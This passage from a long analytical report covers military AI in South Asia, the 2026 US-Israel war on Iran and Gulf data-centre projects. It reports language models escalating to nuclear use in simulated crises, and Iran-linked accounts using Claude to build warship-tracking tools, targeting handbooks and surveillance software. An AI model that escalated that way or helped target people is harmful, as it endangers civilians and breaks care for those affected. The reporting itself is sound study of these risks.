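A real case supports the finding about restraint. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The wargames are less relevant to May 2025 because they tested how a side reacts to losing its own drone, whereas a government whose airbase a drone has attacked may have to respond to the deaths of soldiers.

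### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also put language models in the place of leaders. One of the first such studies was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues. They created eight fictional countries, all played by the same model, and let each country choose from 27 actions, ranging from talks to a nuclear attack, over 14 turns. They tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and played each combination ten times. All five models at times escalated unpredictably, often by building up arms, and a few games ended with nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual safety training, was among the most extreme.

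In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, but no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a fixed end and much more aggressive in games with a deadline. The games with a deadline are the nearest thing to a test of short decision time, but the deadline limited the number of turns, which differs from giving an officer three minutes to read a radar screen.

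*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts who had played through a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions. A model may therefore be a poor stand-in for the particular people who govern India or Pakistan.

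The choice of model also affects how often it recommends escalation. Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model, both downloadable, recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro also leaned towards escalation. These models are now old, but a ministry that picks a model for its price and licence would not notice such a difference unless it tested for it.

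Real leaders face elections, public anger and the risk of dying in a war they start, which may make them more careful or more reckless than wargame players and language models. The scenarios are mostly American or fictional, so they leave out the history of Kashmir and the relations between Pakistan's army and its civilian government. The language model studies also let the model decide, an arrangement that neither India nor Pakistan has adopted. The Indian army says its models summarise and suggest, and a person decides. A more useful experiment would give Indian and Pakistani officers an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, reduce the time they have to decide, and count how often they catch its mistakes.

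### Ways to slow a crisis down

An accident in March 2022 shows why restraint matters. India mistakenly fired an unarmed supersonic missile that spent less than four minutes over Pakistan before it crashed. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. India's silence could have been far more dangerous if either side had automated its response, or if the accident had happened in the middle of a crisis.

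Khan therefore proposes a dedicated hotline for drone incidents and a rule that air-defence crews confirm an ambiguous alert by a separate means before they engage more targets. She also suggests an informal understanding that neither side will launch cyberattacks on networks near nuclear command systems. The two governments already exchange lists of nuclear installations every January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. The agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not the mobile launchers that a targeting system is most likely to misidentify.

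The two governments disagree about wider rules. Pakistan, the weaker side in military technology, calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while India prefers voluntary norms that leave its options open. Neither has said it wants a machine to decide on nuclear use, so Khan suggests they begin by publicly ruling it out. Such a declaration would be easy to make, but neither side could verify it, and it would not cover the faster conventional systems.

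## Israel, Iran and the use of American AI in the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Israel and Iran had already fought for twelve days in June 2025. Neither has a frontier model of its own, but American companies have several, and American forces used at least one to plan strikes. This makes the war the best case for studying whether a frontier model gives an army something that downloaded models and narrower systems cannot.

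### The targeting systems Israel built

Israel had been choosing targets for years with two AI systems that its military intelligence built and used in Gaza. The Belfer Center describes both as software that processes satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Most of what outsiders know about how the systems work comes from reporters at +972 Magazine and Local Call, who interviewed unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in 2023 and 2024.

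Gospel searches intelligence for signs that a building is, say, a rocket store or a commander's house, and recommends it as a target. An analyst decides whether to pass the recommendation on. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the machine had produced 100 targets a day during the Gaza fighting of 2021, compared with the roughly 50 a year the army used to find there. The army attacked about half of the machine's targets.

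Lavender recommends people as targets. Engineers trained the software on records of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned what these men had in common, such as sharing a messaging group with another member or changing phones every few months. It then gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they fitted the pattern. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target, so lowering it lengthened the list. According to the officers, the list reached 37,000 names, and a manual check of several hundred found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said the training records had included civil defence workers, which would have taught the software to score such people as militants.

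Officers also told +972 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The Israeli military rejects this account, calling Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and saying analysts must examine every target independently. Nobody can settle the dispute without the records of those reviews. Either way, Lavender, like India's signals software, is a specialised system whose value comes from years of surveillance. The army did not need a frontier model to build it.

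Israelis have trained language models too. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was training one on intercepted Arabic conversations because commercial models handled the spoken dialects poorly. A former officer put the training data at about 100 billion words, less than a fiftieth of what India's Sarvam 105B was trained on. The Israeli company AI21 Labs has trained general-purpose models from scratch, so Israel arguably passes the training test. But AI21 has raised hundreds of millions of dollars in total, far short of the $12.5 billion a year that the spending test requires.

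### What Israel rented, and Microsoft's cut-off

Recording the phone calls of a whole population requires a lot of storage. In 2021 Israel signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract, Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. Its military also rented storage and AI from Microsoft.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it was just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Staff used Microsoft's service to transcribe and translate intercepted speech, then compared the results with Israel's own targeting systems. Israel therefore relied on foreign companies for storage and much of the language work, and on its own software for choosing targets. Translation errors can still affect targeting, since a mistranslated phrase can put someone on a target list. One officer recalled a machine translation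 that confused the grip of a rocket launcher with a payment, because Arabic uses the same word for both.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The recordings took up about 11,500 terabytes, or some 200 million hours of audio, and were mostly stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to investigate. The investigation found support for parts of the reporting in the company's business records, but Microsoft did not look at the recordings. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled a set of services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

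According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision had not harmed the military's capabilities. The official would probably have said this even if it were false, but the claim is plausible because several companies sell storage and translation, and Microsoft could not disable Gospel or Lavender, which Israel owned. A customer that rented the targeting system itself would have been much more vulnerable to a cutoff. Microsoft acted on its own terms of service, whereas a government order shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026.

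### Claude inside the Maven system

American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and documents on one map. Vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. When an officer selects one, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, already drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

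Anthropic's language model, Claude, came later, when Palantir and Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to put it on classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections by vision models. Batir left the government in 2025, so he was describing the tools' capabilities rather than their use in Iran.

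Officials have confirmed little about the use of AI in the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Cooper named no model, and he said that people always make the final decision on a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The US government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

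The details come from press reports that rely largely on unnamed people. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which reported that Claude's tasks included "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the planning said that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One of them said that planning had gone from taking weeks to happening in nearly real time.

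Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude. It relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says that Claude helps coordinate the other models in Maven but does not recommend targets directly. This is compatible with the Post's account, because the Post's sources credited the targets to Maven and Claude together. But if Joshi is right, the hundreds of targets are weak evidence for the value of a language model, since Maven was producing target lists before it had one.

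Hours before the first strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude while arranging a replacement. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said his department had depended on a single AI vendor and that connecting another to classified systems took a lot of work. Israel had no legal power to keep Microsoft's services if the company withdrew them, but one of the Post's sources said the US government could use its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

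By June the Pentagon had at least one alternative to Claude. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that Maven was using Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. The headline in Hürriyet Daily News goes further than the statements quoted in the article, which are that Grok was in Maven and that Maven was used for the strikes, with no date for when Grok was added. Stanley's statement also supported the government's side in a lawsuit over an xAI data centre, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Still, if the Pentagon could bring in another company's model within four months, Maven did not depend on anything unique to Claude. A good open-weight model might have done as well, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a comparison.

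### How many targets, and who checked them

The table combines American totals reported by CSIS, Hürriyet Daily News, Pradhan (2026) in *The First AI War*, and Klare. The last column is the daily average since the previous total. The totals may not be comparable, because some officials count strikes and others count targets.

| Period from 28 February | Targets struck | Daily average since the previous total |
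|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | over 2,000 | 330 |
| First 10 days | over 5,500 | 580 |
| First 38 days | over 13,000 | 270 |

The pace of strikes fell by about two-thirds after the first day, although the software had not become slower. Planners had prepared target lists before the war. Once these lists ran down, the pace depended on aircraft, munitions and how many targets were still worth hitting. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

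Several people are supposed to check a target before anyone attacks it. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that the military must not strike. Specialists then match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences. Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target.

These checks failed on the first day of the war, when an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. A fence was put up between the two some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

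Pradhan thinks AI-driven identification probably failed to recognise the school as a separate building, but offers no direct evidence. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

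The outdated record is enough to explain the mistake, since an analyst working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. The software may still have contributed. Defense One argues that Maven let planners choose targets faster than they could check them, and a wrong record does far less harm when somebody has time to compare it with a recent photograph. Software could also have made that comparison, but spotting a new fence in satellite images is a job for a vision model, and a better language model would not have helped much.

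### What Iran could get under sanctions

Khamenei ordered a national AI strategy in 2021. Its aims were more domestic research, less dependence on foreign technology and a position as a regional technological power, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a report by the American security company Recorded Future. The last aim suggests some competition for standing with Iran's neighbours, but it is a weak basis for the reaction test because it does not refer to any particular Israeli programme. Sanctions and isolation have since held the plans back.

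Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign open-weight models. The University of Tehran built PersianMind on Meta's Llama 2, and the Iranian company Part AI built Dorna on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In March 2025 the government showed a prototype of a national AI platform. Officials said it used open-source software and would keep working if the internet went down. None of these projects passes the training test. A local model has one advantage in wartime, because Iran's internet blackouts in 2026 would have cut off most people in the country from rented models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 more than three months after the 38 days in the table, too late for the main campaign.

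Iranian hackers got access to stronger AI models by using American ones. Google found that APT42, a state-backed group, had used its Gemini model to write and debug malicious tools and to invent personas to win targets' trust. Recorded Future judges that AI made such groups faster without giving them new abilities. Its clearest evidence is a campaign against Iranian activists. HarfangLab, a security firm that studied the campaign, found many traces of AI in the code, but also signs that the attackers had assembled it hastily and lacked deep technical understanding.

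An Iran-linked account also used Claude against the US Navy. Siasat's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral* reports that the operators wrote a program with Claude's help to track American ships from public sources. They compiled "targeting handbooks" that included sailors' names from photo captions, transponder codes for ships and aircraft, and known flaws in satellite terminals. Ceder (2026), in *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says*, reports that Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities but did not say whether Iran had used the material in an attack.

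Both sides were therefore using Claude, but with very different access. American planners used it on classified networks, connected to secret intelligence. The Iran-linked operators reached it through foreign phone numbers and disguised connections, worked from public data and lost their account when Anthropic noticed them. They probably didn't have Anthropic's best models either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the misuse it found to the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit distillation that involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class.

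AI was more useful to the Iranian government for propaganda and for watching its own citizens. A studio whose customers include the government could produce a two-minute cartoon mocking American leaders in about a day. Two units that Anthropic links to Iranian paramilitary agencies ran 16 Claude accounts, and one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude refused to profile people directly but often helped write the surveillance software.

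Iran's drones may have contained no AI. In June 2025 Ukraine shot down an Iranian-designed Shahed, flown by Russia, that carried an Nvidia Jetson computer and could find its target without GPS. Russia reportedly supplied drone parts to Iran in 2026, so the same equipment may have reached Iranian forces. But Recorded Future knows of no published examination of a drone downed between 28 February and 1 June that found such components. Iran's claims of AI guidance on its Arash-2 drone also lack independent confirmation.

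### Whether the model made the difference

Maven's best-documented benefit is that it lets fewer people do the same targeting work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq War that had over 2,000. Maven did not include Claude until late 2024 at the earliest, so the reduction in staff came from narrower models and from having all the data in one place.

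CSIS attributes a fivefold increase in targeting speed to the language model, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. The figure comes from one unnamed official in Manson's book. Together these would make targeting fifty times faster, but CSIS credits Maven with only a tenfold increase in the number of targets struck on the first day. Even that may overstate Maven's effect. American and allied forces mounted about 1,700 sorties, including some 500 cruise missile launches, on the first day of the main air attack on Iraq in March 2003. Sorties and targets are different measures, so the comparison is loose, but the 2003 attack shows that a very large opening strike was possible without Maven.

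Iran would have gained little from the same software because it lacked the aircraft and munitions to strike 13,000 targets. The killing of Khamenei, the most consequential strike of the war, depended on years of spying. Pradhan, citing the Financial Times, writes that Israel had hacked cameras across Tehran and used the footage to map people's routines. Software for finding patterns in that footage was useful only because Israel already had access to the cameras.

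Iran's cheap weapons did damage despite the technological gap. Its drones reportedly killed six American soldiers in Kuwait and hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates. On 1 March a Kuwaiti fighter, on alert for Iranian attacks, shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. Iran also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and its government survived the war. Recorded Future concludes that Iran's resilience did not depend on having the most advanced AI. Joshi sees "operational excellence" in the American campaign but no clear link between the targets and the aims of the war, and a faster targeting system does not supply one.

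The clearest case of one side copying the other in this war is LUCAS, an attack drone that the United States reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed-136. Each LUCAS costs about 35,000 dollars, while a Tomahawk missile costs 2.4 million dollars, nearly seventy times as much.

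## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: hosting frontier computing

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres, including two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has far bigger plans for AI than Iran or Israel. The UAE and its rival Saudi Arabia have money, land and cheap energy, and American companies are helping both build data centres on the scale that frontier developers use. Their rivalry should become a race for frontier AI if any regional rivalry can.

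### Planned and working capacity

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt site, the largest of its kind outside the United States, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Mohamed's brother and national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun, leads the project. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, at 30 billion dollars, well below the roughly 50 billion per gigawatt implied by Leicht's estimate.

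Gigawatts measure the electricity a data centre draws, so estimating its computing capacity requires converting them into chips. Leicht's benchmark and a recent Saudi order imply that a Blackwell-class chip needs about 1.7 to 2.3 kilowatts. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would power 2 to 3 million chips, close to the 3 million that Leicht counts for one leading American laboratory. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the campus would also use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

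Much less exists so far. The first American chips had arrived by May 2026, according to Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*, which quotes the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba. He said only that Washington had approved "thousands" of them the previous November. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports the developer's assurance in September that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the last quarter of 2026. That part alone would hold roughly 85,000 to 120,000 chips when fully equipped. By comparison, the *Blueprint* counted the equivalent of 79,000 older and weaker chips in the six G7 countries other than the United States.

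Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, was launched in May 2025 and is chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owned all of it until 1 November 2026, when the state oil company Aramco took 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The table combines the Emirati figures with those from EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

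| Project | Plan | Progress by autumn 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus | 5 GW | 1 GW under construction, first 200 MW due by the end of the year | OpenAI, other American companies, Emirati agencies |
| Humain, all sites | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | First Nvidia and AMD systems in service | Saudi ministries and companies, foreign customers |
| Humain's site at Oxagon, in Neom | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction, opening from late 2027 | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company (up to 50 MW) |
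| Humain's October order from Nvidia | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | First 14 MW due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | An unnamed American client (50 MW), Humain's cloud customers |

The October order covers about 5 per cent of Humain's target for 2027, and The National reports that most of it still awaits final contracts. The financing is also modest. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to 293 million dollars for chips drawing about 25 megawatts. At Leicht's price per installed chip, those chips would cost around a billion dollars in full.

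Humain also has AMD chips running in the kingdom, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). Adobe plans to process data for its regional products on Humain's Qualcomm chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. These customers are renting computing to run their own software. Humain's public announcements describe renting out computing more than developing AI models.

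### Hosting a frontier project and owning one

A state hosts frontier computing when the computers are on its territory. It owns a frontier project when it also decides which models to train on them and keeps the resulting weights.

Stargate UAE shows that a country can host frontier computing without fully controlling its use. If 85,000 chips each sustained 10^15 operations a second, a modest assumption for this generation, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Schwab and colleagues use that threshold to identify frontier models. The UAE will therefore soon have enough hardware on its soil for a frontier-scale training run. But under the 2025 agreement, G42 builds the site and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, so Emirati officials cannot simply order such a run.

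OpenAI also keeps ownership of its model weights. It has to load the models onto chips in Abu Dhabi to serve customers from there, but the customers receive only the models' answers. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC, the Emirati state oil company, agreed on 2 November 2026 to use OpenAI's models to plan production and estimate the value of its oil before extracting it. ADNOC is renting a frontier model, as it would be if the chips were in Texas.

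Several parties can switch the service off. OpenAI could end its contracts. Washington could refuse licences for more chips or restrict the models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. The UAE could cut the power or seize the building, but the machines would still need American spare parts and software, and the country would get no newer ones. It would also have to find its own researchers. The German broadcaster DW reports that the UAE does not yet rank in the top tier for AI engineering talent, although its salaries match Silicon Valley's.

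CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes an "asymmetric interdependence" in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on Washington for the technology. American companies can also leave more easily than a half-built campus can find new tenants. Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, and the campus is said to have dropped the Stargate name for its first phase. Winston Ma, a New York University professor they quote, warns that without long commitments from Western companies such projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

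Hosting gives a state control over where its data is stored, but less privacy than it appears to. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an essay on the region's AI strategies, points out that the questions people ask a model are themselves intelligence. An oil company's queries can reveal its production forecasts and trading positions, and a ministry's can reveal which crises it is preparing for. Under the American CLOUD Act, US courts and investigators can demand these records from a US company wherever it keeps them. The ADNOC deal, signed later, involves this kind of information. Woodward and Rogoyski list control over inference and data among the forms of sovereignty that a state without a frontier developer can achieve, but a state gets this control only by running the model itself. Humain could do that with an open-weight model on its own chips.

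### What Washington asked for in return

In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's general framework for chip exports and began to negotiate with each country separately. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) calls this approach transactional. The UAE and Saudi Arabia got different terms.

In 2024, Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. One condition was that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms. Reuters reports that the UAE later agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips. DW, citing the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, dates the break with China to 2023. The dates may differ because G42 separated from its Chinese partners in stages.

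Huawei still provides part of Saudi Arabia's 5G phone network, although Washington has objected since 2019. The American approvals for Saudi chips came with security and reporting requirements, but *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds nothing like the separation from Chinese suppliers that Microsoft required of G42. It suggests that such a demand may be harder to make because of the size of the American relationship with Riyadh. Another possible reason is that G42's chips are going into a much larger project, so a leak to China would do more damage.

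In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 1.7 to 2.3 kilowatts a chip, each company's allowance would need 60 to 80 megawatts, less than half of the first 200 megawatts of capacity at Abu Dhabi. The administration has since relaxed the rules for the UAE, and some companies, including G42, no longer need permission for each purchase, though Washington can withdraw this exemption. The UAE accepted stricter conditions on China than Saudi Arabia did and then got easier licences, so the two states now have different incentives.

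The ban on Chinese ties has not extended to downloadable models. *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Ambassador Al Otaiba as saying in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging". Yet by then an Emirati university had built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, with G42 as a partner. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, also owns a stake in France's Mistral. Washington would find it hard to police the use of Chinese models that anyone can download.

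### Falcon, K2 Think and ALLaM

The UAE came closest to frontier training with Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters that its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023. The institute trained it from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. By the same rule of thumb as for India's Sarvam 105B, the run took about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly five times as many as Sarvam's run three years later, but only about a twenty-fifth of Schwab and colleagues' threshold.

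The institute then moved to smaller models that run on cheap hardware. Its Falcon 3 family of December 2024 had at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1 of May 2025 had at most 34 billion. These are sensible products for a phone or an office server, but a developer trying to catch up with the frontier would have built larger models.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think by giving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model further training in step-by-step reasoning. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2 and K3. Its successor, K2 Think V2 (January 2026), replaced the Chinese base with a 70-billion-parameter model that the university had trained from scratch. This gives the UAE a second developer that passes the training test.

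Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic–English models. The larger early versions started from Llama 2, according to the count by Consensus Drift, but the authority also trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on about 5 trillion tokens. That training took roughly 2 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth as many as Falcon 180B's. Humain now develops the models.

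| Model | Parameters | Trained from scratch? | Operations in the main training run (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE, 2023) | 180 billion | Yes | 4 × 10^24 |
| K2 Think (UAE, 2025) | 32 billion | No, built on Qwen | – |
| K2 Think V2 (UAE, 2026) | 70 billion | Yes | – |
| ALLaM 7B (Saudi Arabia) | 7 billion | Yes | 2 × 10^23 |
| ALLaM 70B (Saudi Arabia) | 70 billion | No, built on Llama 2 | – |
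| Frontier threshold used by Schwab and colleagues | – | – | 10^26 |

No Gulf model is among the fifty top-ranked models that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The Gulf also trails in model size, since Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters as K2 Think V2. Models the size of K2 Think V2 are still useful; ADNOC's in-house assistant, for instance, uses a 70-billion-parameter model and five decades of company data. But ADNOC turned to OpenAI when it wanted to coordinate its whole business.

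### What the UAE buys for war

The Emirati military wants the same kinds of applications as the armies in Ukraine, South Asia and Israel. In November 2025 EDGE, the state defence group, announced a joint venture with the American arms company Anduril. Its main product is Omen, a drone that needs no runway because it takes off vertically before flying like an aeroplane. The UAE ordered the first 50, according to Zawya's *EDGE Group and Anduril Industries to form landmark UAE–US joint venture*, and EDGE gets access to Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating many autonomous machines. Khaleej Times' *UAE, US join forces to build AI-powered drones in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reports that EDGE is investing nearly 200 million dollars and that production is expected by 2028. Anduril had already spent 850 million on the technology.

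The factory will be in Abu Dhabi, but the drone's design comes from California, and some of the venture's projects may need approval from both governments. As with the data centres, the UAE gets the plant and the jobs while an American company updates the key software.

A second company, Abu Dhabi-based DefenseAI, claims to develop its software in the UAE. It launched publicly in November 2026 after three years of working in secret. Gulf News' *DefenseAI launches in the UAE* describes four linked products that handle a headquarters' battle management, display the situation, help staff plan operations and track whether units are ready. The suite is supposed to keep working when one network or site fails, according to The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026). That would be useful in the UAE, where Iran has bombed data centres.

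DefenseAI says it has more than 100 engineers and has deployed its first systems, but its launch announcement includes no customer names, test results or information about which models the software uses. A company with that many engineers could build a good application on someone else's model but could not train a frontier model. Its founder, Hisham Fadel, doesn't claim it could. In Khaleej Times' *UAE push for AI sovereignty extends into defence technology* (2026), he defines sovereignty as enough control over data, software and upgrades, and says it does not require a country to develop every technology itself.

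### Iranian strikes on the data centres

Iran attacked the Gulf's data centres at least twice in 2026. Early in March, in the first days of the war, drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. MEA Tech Watch's *Gulf AI ambitions enter a new geopolitical reality* says that the two Emirati sites took direct hits, that the attacks cut power and started fires, and that people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi temporarily could not use digital payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. In July the Guard said it had struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage to two of them, according to Fattah and colleagues.

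Amazon's confirmation of the March damage and the July satellite images leave little doubt that the strikes happened, but their severity is harder to establish. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found signs that the Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes. Amazon's service notices are a better guide, and on 11 September, six months after the first attack, they still listed disruption in the region. Saudi Arabia restored full oil output within weeks of the 2019 strikes on its Abqaiq plant, thanks to spare capacity and quick repairs. Amazon may be recovering more slowly partly by choice, since rebuilding makes little sense while the attacks continue.

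Iran said it struck the sites because they supported military operations. According to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, the Amazon infrastructure that hosted Gulf banks and public services was also processing targeting data for American forces, and nobody had meaningfully consulted the Gulf governments before the war began. A host country may thus have no say in how foreign users operate the data centers on its territory and no protection from the attacks this use provokes. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle sites.

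CSIS also argues that the states less closely aligned with Washington, namely Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, suffered less. The pattern could also reflect distance, the location of American bases, or which data centres were already open. Then, on 10 October, a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed the investment conference at which Humain's chief executive was due to speak.

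The attacks changed plans for the Emirati campus, although it had not been hit. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Four sources said that the 5-gigawatt campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, and officials were considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive military data, sites inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Both accounts can be accurate, because the first phase is going ahead on the original site with some added protection.

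A security contractor quoted by Fattah and colleagues estimates that physical protection adds 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a project, while Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* expects security and war insurance to add 15 to 20 per cent to the cost of new projects. On a 30-billion-dollar project, the upper estimates come to about 2 billion and 6 billion dollars respectively. Neither includes the air-defence missiles that the state would have to supply.

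Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that the alarm is overdone and that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate but failed. Events since then partly support him. TechRound, a British business site, notes that contracts and chips were already in place and the projects went on. In July, MGX raised 49 billion dollars for AI deals. But a financier who advises data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that foreign investors are split, with some going ahead almost as before and others waiting.

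### Tenants, rivals and the three tests

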